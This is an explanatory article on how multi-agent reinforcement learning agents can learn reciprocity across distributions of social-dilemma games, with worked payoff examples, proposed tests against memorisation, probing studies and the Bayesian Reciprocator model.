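# Learning to cooperate across a distribution of games

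## What would it mean to cooperate in a game never met in training?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Its best-known successes came in contests with a winner and a loser, such as Go. Many other situations are social dilemmas, in which each party can gain by taking advantage of the other, but all end up worse off if they all try. Researchers have long studied these dilemmas through small games with fixed payoffs. They usually train and test an agent on the same game, which leaves it unclear whether an agent that cooperates there would cooperate in other games. Some researchers therefore train agents on many randomly drawn games, then test them on a game that was not included in training.

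### Four games from one kind of table

The simplest social dilemmas are matrix games. Two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect, and a table gives the payoffs. The running example below comes from *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020). The entries are the agent's own payoffs, and the game looks the same from the co-player's side.

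| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | R = 2 | S = −2 |
| Agent defects | T = 4 | P = 0 |

The letters stand for the reward for mutual cooperation, the punishment for mutual defection, the temptation to defect on a cooperator, and the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector. The table shows a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player earns 2 more by defecting whatever the co-player does, yet two defectors get 0 each while two cooperators get 2 each.

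*Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality* sorts the common games of this type with two comparisons. If T is greater than R, a player has a reason to defect on a cooperator (greed). If P is greater than S, a player has a reason to defect on a defector (fear). The examples below keep R = 2 and P = 0 and change only T and S.

| Game | Ordering | Example | Best reply in a single round |
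|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R and P > S | T = 4, S = −2 | Defect in either case |
| Stag Hunt | R > T and P > S | T = 1, S = −2 | Do what the co-player does |
| Chicken, or Snowdrift | T > R and S > P | T = 3, S = 0.5 | Do the opposite of the co-player |
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | T = 1, S = 1 | Cooperate in either case |

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) defines a social dilemma as a matrix game in which R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and greed, fear or both are present. Harmony has neither greed nor fear, so it is a useful control, because an agent that defects there has misread the game. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) applies the same conditions to each player separately, so the definition also covers games in which one player has more at stake than the other.

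Since only T and S changed in the examples, each game can be plotted as a point on a plane. *Network Fluctuations Hinder Cooperation in Evolutionary Games* fixes R = 1 and P = 0 and varies T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1, so that each of the four games occupies one quarter of the resulting square. Halving every payoff in the running example puts it at T = 2, S = −1, the corner where both greed and fear are greatest. A distribution of games is a rule for sampling points from a space like this.

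### Repeated play

A selfish player has no reason to cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Repeating the game can create a reason, because the co-player's next move may depend on what the player does now.

Three fixed strategies are common in this field: always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's previous move. Over ten rounds of the running example, always-cooperate loses 20 points to always-defect, whereas tit-for-tat loses 2, both in the first round. Two tit-for-tat players earn 20 each. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, add that tit-for-tat offers a way back to cooperation after an accidental defection and is easy to explain to a partner. Tit-for-tat is the standard example of reciprocity, which means cooperating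 more with co-players who cooperate than with co-players who defect. Always-cooperate would produce plenty of cooperation in a new game but no reciprocity.

Whether repetition helps cooperation depends on how much players value future payoffs. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a player puts on the next round's payoff relative to this round's. δ can also be read as the chance that play continues after each round, in which case the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), or ten at δ = 0.9.

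Suppose the co-player follows the harshest conditional strategy, known as grim: cooperate until the first defection, then defect forever. A player who always cooperates earns R in every round, which sums to R/(1 − δ). A player who defects at once earns T, then P in every later round, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

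The right-hand side is the critical discount factor. For the running example it is (4 − 2)/(4 − 0) = 0.5. At δ = 0.9, cooperating against grim is worth 20 and defecting is worth 4.

The condition 2R > T + S also applies to repeated play. Without it, cooperating in every round might not be the best joint plan, because two players could earn more by taking turns exploiting each other. In the running example, taking turns earns each player an average of 1 per round, while steady cooperation earns 2.

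A discount factor above the threshold makes mutual cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled laboratory data on 2,415 people from 15 papers. By their seventh repeated game, about 14% of people cooperated in the first round when δ was below the threshold, and about 49% when it was above. One reason is that the formula leaves out S, the payoff from cooperating with someone who defects, because it assumes the player is certain that the co-player will cooperate. If the player instead thinks the co-player is equally likely to play grim or always-defect, the threshold in the running example rises from 0.5 to 2/3. Andres (2023), in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, varied S in an experiment and found that people cooperated more when it was higher. Two games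 can therefore have the same critical discount factor but differ in how risky it is to cooperate first.

### Why selfish learners usually defect

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation at each step, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. Its policy assigns probabilities to actions based on its observations, and in most current work a neural network computes the policy. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected value of the return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the formal definitions.

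The simplest way to train two agents together is to let each maximise its own return and, as Leibo and colleagues describe it, regard the other as part of the environment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this usually ends in mutual defection. Early in training both policies are close to random, and neither responds to the other's moves. Defecting therefore earns 2 extra points in every round, so training makes both agents defect more. Once they mostly defect, an agent that tries cooperating meets a defector and earns less than if it had defected too.

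This happens even where the odds favour cooperation. At δ = 0.9 in the running example, grim earns 20 against itself and −2 against always-defect, while always-defect earns 4 against grim and 0 against itself. Grim is therefore the better choice when the chance of meeting another grim player is above one in nine. Baker trained selfish agents on this payoff table, with a 0.1 chance of stopping after each round, and they learned to defect throughout. Lerer and Peysakhovich simplified the problem further by using policies that see only the last pair of moves and start as though both players had just cooperated. These learners could have played tit-for-tat or grim, but cooperation emerged reliably only after the payoffs were changed enough to make cooperating the better move in a single round, which removed the dilemma. They explain that mutual defection has the larger "basin of attraction",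 meaning that more starting points lead to it.

The failure comes from pairing learners with each other, not from reinforcement learning itself. An agent that trains against a fixed tit-for-tat player learns to cooperate. According to Baker, an agent whose training partners are half tit-for-tat and half always-defect learns to follow its partner's lead. So what a learner encounters in training matters a great deal, and using a wider range of games is one way to change it.

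### Dilemmas on a grid

In a matrix game, one of the available moves is labelled "cooperate", but no single move is cooperative in itself in a gridworld, a simple video game where agents move around a board of squares and collect things. Leibo and colleagues argue that cooperation in such games is a property of whole policies, and often a matter of degree. In their game Gathering, two players earn a point for each apple and can fire a beam that earns nothing directly but removes the other player for a while. Agents learned to use the beam often where apples were scarce and less where they were plentiful, and the researchers treated frequent use as defection.

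To decide whether such a game is a social dilemma, researchers play cooperative and defecting policies against each other and enter the average returns in a payoff table. Lerer and Peysakhovich used Coins, a gridworld in which two players on a 5 × 5 board earn 1 point for any coin they pick up, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Agents that trained selfishly grabbed every coin, while agents that trained on the sum of both players' rewards took only their own colour. When a selfish agent played a cooperative one, the selfish agent averaged about 109 (T) and the cooperative agent about −56 (S). Two cooperative agents averaged about 68 each (R), and two selfish agents about 2 each (P). These payoffs make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma.

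The table leaves out some things that affect cooperation. Gathering and Wolfpack, a hunting game that rewards both wolves if they are close to the prey when it is captured, both reduce to the Prisoner's Dilemma, but Leibo and colleagues found a factor that encourages cooperation in one and discourages it in the other. An agent in an unfamiliar gridworld also has to work out which behaviour counts as cooperating before it can reciprocate, a problem that is mostly absent from matrix games.

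### Training on a distribution of games

Meta-learning is training over many tasks so that an agent adapts quickly to a new one. For games, the objective can be written as

J(θ) = E over games G drawn from p(G) of [ expected return in G of an agent with weights θ ].

The inner expectation is the usual objective of reinforcement learning, and the outer one averages it over the game distribution p(G). In the inner loop of training, the agent plays one sampled game and adapts to it. In the outer loop, the training algorithm changes the weights so that this adaptation works better on average. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes a version in which the agent has a recurrent network, with an internal memory that resets when each new game begins. At test time the weights stay frozen, but the memory still changes with each move and reward, so the agent can change its behaviour during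 play, which is called in-context adaptation.

When the tasks are social dilemmas, they can vary in their payoffs, co-player and length of play. Changing the payoffs can change the kind of game. The co-player might always defect, play tit-for-tat or be another learner. The length of play matters because raising δ from 0.4 to 0.6 in the running example makes mutual cooperation sustainable, even though every payoff stays the same. A study that varies only the co-player may show that an agent can tell reciprocators from defectors, but it gives no direct evidence about how the agent would respond to new payoffs.

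An "unseen" game can be a new draw from the training distribution or a game outside it. *METTA* (2026), a recent paper on meta-reinforcement learning, follows the usual convention and tests agents on unknown tasks from the training distribution. If training drew T from between 3 and 5 and kept the other payoffs fixed, T = 4.2 would probably be new to the agent, but it would lie among values the agent had trained on. A Stag Hunt with T = 1 would lie outside the distribution. Beck and colleagues note that generalising is harder in such cases, and that meta-learning can fit its procedure to the training tasks at the expense of generality.

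How an agent plays zero-shot, meaning in an unseen game with no further weight updates, also depends on whether it can observe the payoffs. If the payoffs are visible, the network receives T, R, P and S as inputs and can treat a Harmony game differently from a Prisoner's Dilemma on the first move. If they are hidden, the agent must rely on its history. Beck and colleagues describe the task's identity as a hidden state, about which past observations, actions and rewards carry information. There is no history before the first move of a matrix game, so unless something else identifies the game, the agent must start with the same probability of cooperating in every game.

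Even later in the game, each round reveals only one cell of the payoff table. An agent that cooperates with a cooperator keeps seeing R = 2, which fits the running example and the Stag Hunt above equally well. To find out whether T is 4 or 1, it would have to defect, and against a grim co-player a single defection would end cooperation for good. So when payoffs are hidden, a cooperative opening is no evidence that the agent has recognised a dilemma. When payoffs are visible, the agent can recognise the dilemma from the start, but it can reciprocate towards an unknown co-player only from the second round on, because reciprocity is a response to what the co-player has done.

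An agent trained this way may learn a general rule that uses the payoffs (given or inferred), the likely length of play and the co-player's record to cooperate conditionally when that benefits the agent. Such a rule should carry over to the payoffs that *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021) used with human subjects (T = 120, R = 75, P = 30), because the critical discount factor is again 0.5. The agent may instead store responses that suit the games it trained on, and these can fail when someone rescales the payoffs, swaps the action labels or redraws the map. Both kinds of agent could earn identical scores on the training games, so telling them apart requires tests that change the game.

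## How can reciprocity be told from memorised responses?

An agent that has memorised its responses can fail in two ways when the game or its co-player changes. It may keep behaving the same way when it should act differently, or it may change its behaviour when the same problem only looks different.

### Three agents with the same training record

Suppose three agents train at δ = 0.7 on only two games and can see the payoffs. One game is the running example, a Prisoner's Dilemma with (T, R, P, S) = (4, 2, 0, −2). The other is a Harmony game with larger payoffs, (8, 10, 4, 6). All three agents learn to play tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma and to cooperate unconditionally in Harmony, but each produces this behaviour in a different way.

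- The memoriser stores both responses. In a new game it reuses the response from the training game with the closest payoffs, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of four numbers.
- The ordering agent checks only whether T > R and P > S, and plays tit-for-tat in every Prisoner's Dilemma.
- The payoff-weighing agent also works out the critical discount factor, (T − R)/(T − P). In a Prisoner's Dilemma it plays tit-for-tat if δ is at least that high and always defects if it is not.

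| New game (T, R, P, S) | Critical discount factor | Memoriser | Ordering agent | Payoff-weighing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4.2, 2, 0, −2) | 0.52 | Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat |
| (12, 8, 4, 0) | 0.5 | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat |
| (10, 6, 5, 0) | 0.8 | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Always defect |

The game with T = 4.2 is too close to the running example to tell any agents apart. The game (12, 8, 4, 0) is the running example with every payoff doubled and then raised by 4. Its critical discount factor is still 0.5, but its larger payoffs put it closer to the Harmony game (distance 7.5) than to the running example (distance 11.0). The memoriser therefore cooperates unconditionally, and a defector can exploit it in every round.

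In the low-gain game, (10, 6, 5, 0), mutual cooperation earns each player only 1 point more per round than mutual defection, while defecting on a cooperator earns 4 more than cooperating. Against grim, always cooperating earns an expected 6/0.3 = 20 points, and always defecting earns 10 + 0.7 × 5/0.3, or about 21.7. In the running example, the same calculation gives 6.7 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. Both games are Prisoner's Dilemmas, so the ordering agent treats them alike, and only the payoff-weighing agent switches to defection in the low-gain game.

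The ordering agent's mistake doesn't show in self-play, where each agent plays a copy of itself. In the low-gain game, two ordering agents cooperate and earn 20 each, as do two memorisers, while two payoff-weighing agents defect and earn about 16.7 each. Ranking the agents by these scores would put the payoff-weighing agent last.

Real learners respond less sharply to changes in the discount factor (δ) than a player who weighs payoffs perfectly. Duffy and colleagues had people play against computer opponents in a game with a critical discount factor of 0.5. A perfect player would never cooperate below that value and always cooperate above it. First-round cooperation instead rose from 9.5% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7. It therefore makes sense to measure how much cooperation changes between games rather than expect it to go from never to always.

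### Seven tests

| Test | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|
| New payoffs inside the training range | A lookup table of the exact training payoffs |
| A whole class of games held out, such as Chicken | Responses that suit only the classes in training |
| Swapped action labels | A preference for an action's name or position |
| All payoffs multiplied by a positive constant and shifted by another | Responses tied to the size or sign of the numbers |
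| The same game against always-cooperate and always-defect | Behaviour that ignores the co-player |
| A change of game midway with the same co-player | Treating a familiar co-player as a stranger in each new game |
| Comparison with a nearest-neighbour baseline | Success that comes from copying the closest training game |

New payoffs inside the training range are the weakest test, because a network can pass by blending the responses it learned for nearby games. Studies also need to report results from inside and outside the range separately. *Payoff-Aware Prediction of Population Game Dynamics* (2026) does this for models that predict how a population's strategies change over time. Some models' errors rose sharply on payoffs held out of training, and an average over all payoffs would have partly hidden the increase. Those models only predict play, but the same problem arises with agents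 that play the games.

Holding out a whole class of games makes a harder test, and Chicken is a good class to hold out because it reverses the best reply to a defector. Spiliopoulos (2015), in *Transfer of conflict and cooperation from experienced games to new games*, used this design with neural networks that turn a payoff table directly into action probabilities. He trained each network on one of seven classes of games and tested it on the others. The training pushed the networks towards the best reply in a single round, so the test can show whether they read payoffs correctly but reveals little about reciprocity.

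In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used meta-learning to find a rule that updates an agent's policy after every 20-round match. They trained the rule on the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, then froze it and used it in two held-out classes of game, Chicken and Stag Hunt. They call this zero-shot transfer, but the agent began each new game with a random policy and kept updating its weights over 50 matches. So the agent still learned each new game by playing it, and only the update rule came from the Prisoner's Dilemma.

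In a Chicken tournament against other learning methods, the transferred rule earned 1.81 points per round, compared with 2.105 for a rule trained on Chicken itself. In Stag Hunt, training on the game itself added 0.25 points per round. Without these comparisons, a low score in a new game could mean only that the game or the opponents were difficult. In a larger Chicken tournament, two of the opponents drove straight and the agent mostly crashed into them, earning 0 per round when swerving would have earned 1. Refusing to yield to a defector is the right reply in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the agent may have learned this response in training.

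Swapping the action labels tests for memorisation because it leaves the game unchanged but reorders the numbers that the network receives. The test is less sensitive for tit-for-tat, since copying the co-player's last move works whatever the moves are called. If the swap makes the first action defection, an agent that has memorised "open with the first action, then copy" goes wrong only in the opening round. Over ten rounds it would defect once against always-cooperate and ten times against always-defect, while true tit-for-tat would defect zero and nine times. The difference between the two counts is nine for both agents, so only the opening move distinguishes them. Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by applying their rule under both labellings and averaging the results. Language models have no such safeguard, and Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic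 Play?*, found that the models they tested favoured particular action letters, which partly explained their poor choices.

Multiplying every payoff by a positive constant a and adding a constant b leaves the critical discount factor, (T − R)/(T − P), unchanged, because b cancels in each difference and a cancels in the ratio. An agent that understood the original game should therefore play the new one in the same way. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (Marris, Gemp and Piliouras, 2023) proves a more general result for games played once. A game's equilibria, the combinations of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, stay the same even if the amount added to a player's payoffs depends on what the other player does.

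That extra freedom does not apply to repeated games. Suppose an experimenter adds 2 to a player's payoff in the running example whenever the co-player cooperates, making the payoffs (6, 4, 0, −2). Defecting still pays 2 more in any single round, but the critical discount factor falls from 0.5 to 1/3. In repeated games, the experimenter therefore has to add the same constant to all four payoffs.

Shifting the payoffs can also expose false reciprocity. An agent might cooperate until it receives a negative reward and defect from then on. In the running example, this agent seems to punish defectors, because a defector gives it −2 in the first round and a cooperator never gives it less than 2. If the experimenter adds 10 to every payoff, no reward is negative, and the agent cooperates with a defector indefinitely.

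The memoriser in the worked example is a nearest-neighbour baseline, and its behaviour depends on how it measures distance. Marris and colleagues define a distance that compares the incentives in a single round. It places the running example and the low-gain game only about 0.16 apart, out of a maximum of 4.44, even though the right behaviour in one is the opposite of that in the other at δ = 0.7. Rescaling every game so that R = 1 and P = 0 works better for repeated play. The running example then has T = 2 and S = −1, and the low-gain game has T = 5 and S = −5. The low-gain game is still closer to the running example than to the Harmony game, so this improved baseline plays tit-for-tat in the low-gain game, as the ordering agent does. An agent can beat the baseline only in games where copying the behaviour from the closest training game is wrong, so the test set needs to include some of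 these games.

### Changing the co-player, or keeping it

The most direct test of reciprocity keeps the game fixed and compares how often an agent defects against a partner that always defects and against one that always cooperates. Baker used this measure and, in one analysis, counted a policy as reciprocal if it defected at least one more time against the defector. An agent that chose its moves by flipping a coin would meet this threshold in about 41% of single pairs of ten-round games, so the experimenter must average over many games.

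An agent can also memorise co-players. Lee and colleagues trained their rule against copies of itself and simple learners, but a fifth of the training weight went to co-players that almost always cooperated or almost always defected, so the two standard test opponents were already familiar. *Options as responses* (2019) shows how much familiarity can matter. Its agents learned by playing one another, then met unfamiliar fixed strategies in the same game. Two standard types of agent scored barely above chance, and the best type earned only part of what agents earned when they trained directly against those strategies. A thorough test of reciprocity would include both unfamiliar games and unfamiliar co-players, such as one that cooperates for five rounds and then stops.

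Changing the game while keeping the co-player tests whether the agent has learned something about the co-player that still applies when the payoffs change. People seem to carry over this kind of learning. According to *Cognitive Model of Trust Dynamics Predicts Human Behavior*, pairs who had already played Chicken cooperated more in a Prisoner's Dilemma, while pairs who had already played the Prisoner's Dilemma were more likely to take turns in Chicken. Neither the similarity of the games nor an expectation that the other player would repeat past behaviour explained the effects in both orders. Juvina and colleagues, who reported the effects, proposed that players carry over mutual trust.

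The same test for an artificial agent needs a control, because a recurrent network might just repeat its last action. An experimenter could run ten rounds of the running example with a cooperative or a hostile co-player, then switch to (12, 8, 4, 0) without resetting the agent's memory. In half the trials, the agent would also see its co-player replaced at the switch. If the earlier experience affects the agent's first move after the switch only when the co-player stays the same, the agent has carried over trust or distrust, but if the effect is just as strong with a stranger, the agent has only continued a habit.

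### Two measurements instead of one

Reciprocity and dilemma recognition call for different comparisons. Let D(G, c) be the share of rounds in which an agent defects in game G against co-player c. Then

reciprocity in G = D(G, always-defect) − D(G, always-cooperate)

dilemma recognition = D(G₂, c) − D(G₁, c),

where G₁ can sustain cooperation, G₂ cannot, and the co-player c is the same in both. The table gives the scores of four simple agents over ten rounds, with the running example as G₁, the low-gain game as G₂ and always-cooperate as c.

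| Agent | Cooperation with a copy, averaged over both games | Reciprocity in the running example | Reciprocity in the low-gain game | Dilemma recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat in both games | 100% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Always cooperates in the running example, always defects in the low-gain game | 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Payoff-weighing agent | 50% | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

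The agents with perfect cooperation are the ones that do not distinguish between the games, and one of them does not respond to its co-player either. Tit-for-tat reciprocates without recognising which games are dilemmas. The agent that picks a fixed action for each game does recognise them, but it does not reciprocate. The payoff-weighing agent does both, but an experimenter who tested it only in the low-gain game would find no reciprocity, because defecting there is the better choice against both cooperators and defectors.

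Average cooperation also depends on which games are in the test. If half of them are Harmony games and half are Prisoner's Dilemmas, a purely short-sighted agent cooperates half the time without ever giving up a point for the sake of future cooperation.

Lee and colleagues give an example of high cooperation without reciprocity. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of their agent cooperated in 93.4% of rounds. When the same agent played a naive learner, which adjusts its policy as though its opponent were fixed, the agent's changing behaviour led the learner to cooperate. By the end, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and the agent in only 16.4%. The agent was exploiting its partner, which could not be seen from the self-play results.

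A co-player with a simple, fixed strategy helps when testing for dilemma recognition. Duffy and colleagues found that people adjusted to δ much more strongly against computer opponents than people typically do against each other, probably because they could be sure how the computers would react. Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found that cooperation declined to low levels as people gained experience in games where it was not an equilibrium. An agent that adapts in context might likewise start the low-gain game cooperatively and then adjust, so its first move and its later play should be scored separately.

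### Reading the agent's hidden state

Behaviour cannot show why an agent cooperates in the low-gain game. The agent may not have noticed that the payoffs are different, or it may have noticed and cooperated anyway, as an agent that values both players' rewards would. Researchers can look inside the network for evidence of which explanation is right. A network's hidden state is the set of numbers it computes internally, including a recurrent network's memory. A probe is a small model, usually linear, that learns to predict some fact from the hidden state while the network's weights stay fixed.

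*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) used probes on agents that played a cooking game with partners of varying skill. Each agent could tell its partner which of two tasks to do. At the start of an episode, the probes predicted a partner's speed no better than a baseline trained on random numbers, but they improved as the agent gained experience with the partner. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through with one of opposite strengths, the agent's hidden state shifted to match the new partner and the agent reassigned the work. The probes did much worse on agents that had trained without control over their partners. This suggests that agents learn to represent information about a partner mainly when they can use it.

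The cooking game rewards both players equally, so it contains no dilemma. The probes' test was also easier than it might appear, because the researchers split episodes by random seed and each probe's test episodes featured co-players from its training episodes. A probe for reciprocity or game type should be tested on new co-players and new payoffs, because otherwise the probe itself may be memorising.

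Linear probes can also mislead when the network sees the payoffs. For a Prisoner's Dilemma at δ = 0.7, the condition for sustaining cooperation is R ≥ 0.3T + 0.7P, which depends only on a weighted sum of the network's inputs. A linear probe could therefore succeed on any network that keeps a copy of the payoffs, even if the network never compares them. Varying δ makes the probe's task harder, because the condition then involves products of δ and the payoffs. Another safeguard is to train a second probe on the raw inputs and check whether the probe on the hidden state does better.

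Sobotka and colleagues included that control in a study of three language models playing repeated two-action games with random payoffs. Each opponent followed a fixed strategy that the model had to infer. The raw-input probe did almost as well as the hidden-state probe at estimating an opponent's strategy, which mostly requires counting its past moves. But the raw-input probe stayed near chance at identifying the game's equilibrium or the opponent's type. The hidden-state probe did clearly better on both, so the models had computed something beyond a record of the prompt.

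The models often failed to act on what the probes could decode about the opponent's strategy. Choosing the best reply to the decoded strategy would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. When the researchers pushed the hidden state towards a different belief about the opponent, the model's choices moved in the expected direction in only about 70% of trials, against 50% by chance. However, in the condition where probes had the most trouble identifying the opponent's type, the larger models chose the best reply more often than in the easier conditions, possibly by working directly from the payoffs and past moves. The opponents never reacted to what the model did, so the results are about reading an opponent and don't show whether the models would reciprocate.

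## Can one rule of reciprocity serve every game?

Tit-for-tat works only if a player knows which move counts as cooperation. When the payoffs change every round, the same move may help the co-player in one round and harm it in the next. Kleiman-Weiner (2019), in *Précis for "Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence"*, argues that agents with such strategies know how to act in one setting but have no abstract knowledge of reciprocity. However, researchers have written rules by hand that refer to payoffs instead of moves, and these rules provide a standard for judging agents that learn.

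### Copying moves when the payoffs change

In *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, Qi and Vul (2020) ran a tournament in which each pair of agents played 100 rounds, with new payoffs each round. One agent played tit-for-tat. The other six maximised their own payoff plus λ times the co-player's, with λ fixed at 1 (altruistic), 0 (selfish) or −1 (spiteful). For each value of λ, one agent assumed its co-player moved at random, and another inferred the co-player's λ from its past choices.

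Tit-for-tat took over the simulated population when every round was a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it declined quickly when the rounds covered many kinds of symmetric game. When the payoffs could also differ between the players, it earned no more than an agent that chose at random.

Selfish agents won in both of the more varied settings. In the symmetric games, the population settled at about 70% selfish agents without inference and 30% selfish agents with it. In the least restricted games, selfish agents with inference took over. So inferring what a co-player wants did not by itself produce reciprocity. Because λ was fixed, an agent could use its inferences to predict a generous co-player's moves but could not become more generous in return.

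*A Minimally Constrained Environment for the Study of Cooperation* (Damer and Gini, 2008) had already described an agent that adjusts its generosity. Two players meet many times but play each game only once. Most of the games have 16 moves per player and random payoffs between 0 and 1. The agent modifies the game by adding to its own payoff the opponent's payoff multiplied by a number called the agent's attitude. It then plays its part in an equilibrium of the modified game. It also estimates the opponent's attitude from past moves and sets its own accordingly. In simulations, two players with positive attitudes both earned more than two indifferent players. The temptation to defect was generally stronger when the payoffs came from a bell-shaped distribution.

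### Caring about a co-player in proportion to trust

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, developed an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator. "Theory of mind" is the ability to infer other people's beliefs and desires from what they do. The agent's utility, the quantity it tries to maximise, is

Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σ Bᵢⱼ × Rⱼ, summed over all other players j.

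Rᵢ is the agent's own payoff, Rⱼ is player j's payoff, and Bᵢⱼ is the agent's belief, between 0 and 1, that player j has this utility function. The agent values player j's payoff as much as its own when Bᵢⱼ is 1, and is selfish when Bᵢⱼ is 0.

The agent will give up c of its own payoff to give someone a benefit b if B × b > c. In matrix games, the same utility makes it cooperate when B > (T − R)/(R − S) if it expects its co-player to cooperate, and when B > (P − S)/(T − P) if it expects defection. The table applies these two conditions to games from the earlier sections.

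| Game (T, R, P, S) | Belief needed if it expects cooperation | Belief needed if it expects defection |
|---|---|---|
| Running example (4, 2, 0, −2) | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
| Running example, doubled and raised by 4 (12, 8, 4, 0) | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
| Low-gain game (10, 6, 5, 0) | Above 2/3 | Never cooperates |
| Stag Hunt (1, 2, 0, −2) | Any | Never cooperates |
| Chicken (3, 2, 0, 0.5) | Above 2/3 | Any |
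| Harmony (8, 10, 4, 6) | Any | Any |

The agent cooperates unconditionally in Harmony, does what it expects the co-player to do in the Stag Hunt, and needs some trust before it cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Rescaling the payoffs does not change this behavior, and swapping the action labels would not either, since the utility does not depend on them.

These conditions do not include the discount factor, because the agent maximises its utility in the current game alone. Two Reciprocators that trust each other value each other's payoffs, so they cooperate in the low-gain game even at δ = 0.7, where the payoff-weighing agent of the previous section defects.

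### Working through one update

Players cannot see each other's utility functions, so the Reciprocator infers them from behaviour. After each action it applies Bayes' rule:

new belief in a type ∝ probability that this type would take the action × old belief in the type.

Suppose Bob, a Reciprocator, is watching Alice, who can either give up 1 so that he gains 3 ("give") or do nothing ("keep"). Bob initially thinks there is a 0.5 chance that Alice is a Reciprocator, a 0.25 chance that she is selfish and a 0.25 chance that she is an altruist, who values everyone's payoffs equally. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues chose 0.5 to encourage cooperation at the start, and they report that their results hold for other values.

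Bob first works out what each type would do. A selfish player would keep and an altruist would give. A Reciprocator who also starts with a belief of 0.5 would give too, because she values Bob's gain of 3 at 1.5 and loses only 1 by giving.

Bob also has to allow for mistakes. With an error rate of ε, the paper gives the intended action probability 1 − ε and each other action probability ε divided by the number of actions. At ε = 0.1, a selfish player keeps with probability 0.9, and each of the other two types keeps with probability 0.05. If Alice keeps, Bob's beliefs change as follows.

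| Alice's type | Old belief | Probability of "keep" | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | 0.50 | 0.90 if selfish, here 0.05 | 0.0250 | 0.095 |
| Selfish | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.2250 | 0.857 |
| Altruist | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.048 |

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.2625, gives the new beliefs. Bob would previously have given whenever the benefit to Alice was more than twice the cost to him, but now the benefit has to be more than 10.5 times the cost.

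The exact figure depends on how errors work. The paper's two probabilities, 0.9 and 0.05, add up to 0.95, and its methods section describes an error as taking a different action than intended. If the whole 0.1 goes to the other action, Bob's belief falls to 0.167, and the benefit must be more than six times the cost for him to cooperate. Either way, he would refuse to pay 1 to give Alice 3.

Bob would interpret Alice's "keep" differently if he had just refused to give to her. If she were a Reciprocator, her belief in Bob would then be only 0.095, so his gain of 3 would be worth about 0.29 to her, and she would keep. Bob's belief that she is a Reciprocator would therefore rise from 0.5 to about 0.65. Tit-for-tat would treat both refusals as defections.

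The interpretation also depends on the payoffs. If giving Bob 3 had cost Alice 2 instead of 1, a Reciprocator with a belief of 0.5 would have kept even at the start. Alice's refusal would again have raised Bob's belief to about 0.65.

### Beliefs about beliefs

To interpret Alice's action, Bob needs to know what she believes about him. Her beliefs depend on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on without end. A common solution is to stop after a few levels, but Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues note that this makes beliefs unstable and that the number of models grows exponentially.

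Their agent uses a shared belief instead. Bob works out what an outsider would conclude about him after seeing everything he and Alice have both seen, and treats that as Alice's opinion. Alice can make the same calculation, so neither has to reason further about what the other thinks. In the example, both saw Bob refuse, so both can work out that a Reciprocator in Alice's place would assign him a belief of 0.095.

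In games with more players, the agent keeps a separate set of beliefs for each group of players who witnessed the same events. One set is enough if everything happens in public. If different players see different events, N players may need up to 2ᴺ sets, or 1,024 for ten players. The method also assumes everyone who witnesses an event sees it correctly. If Alice mistakes a gift for a refusal, she and Bob will draw different conclusions, but each will assume they agree.

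### A new game every round

To test the agent, the researchers built the Game Generator, which produces a new decision each round. In the evolutionary simulations, it selects one player to decide and one or two potential recipients. It then draws a random number of possible gifts. Each gift has a cost c, which averages 1, and gives the recipient c + b, where the extra benefit b averages 5. The decision-maker can always choose to do nothing. The options appear in random order without labels, so tit-for-tat has no "cooperate" move to copy.

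This distribution favours cooperation. The recipient of a gift always gains more than the giver loses, with an average gain of 6 and an average loss of 1. Because the giver's loss follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, about 37% of the possible gifts take nothing from the giver. Only one player decides at a time, so the generator never produces a simultaneous Stag Hunt or Chicken. The simulations therefore test the rule on a wide range of giving decisions but not on every kind of game.

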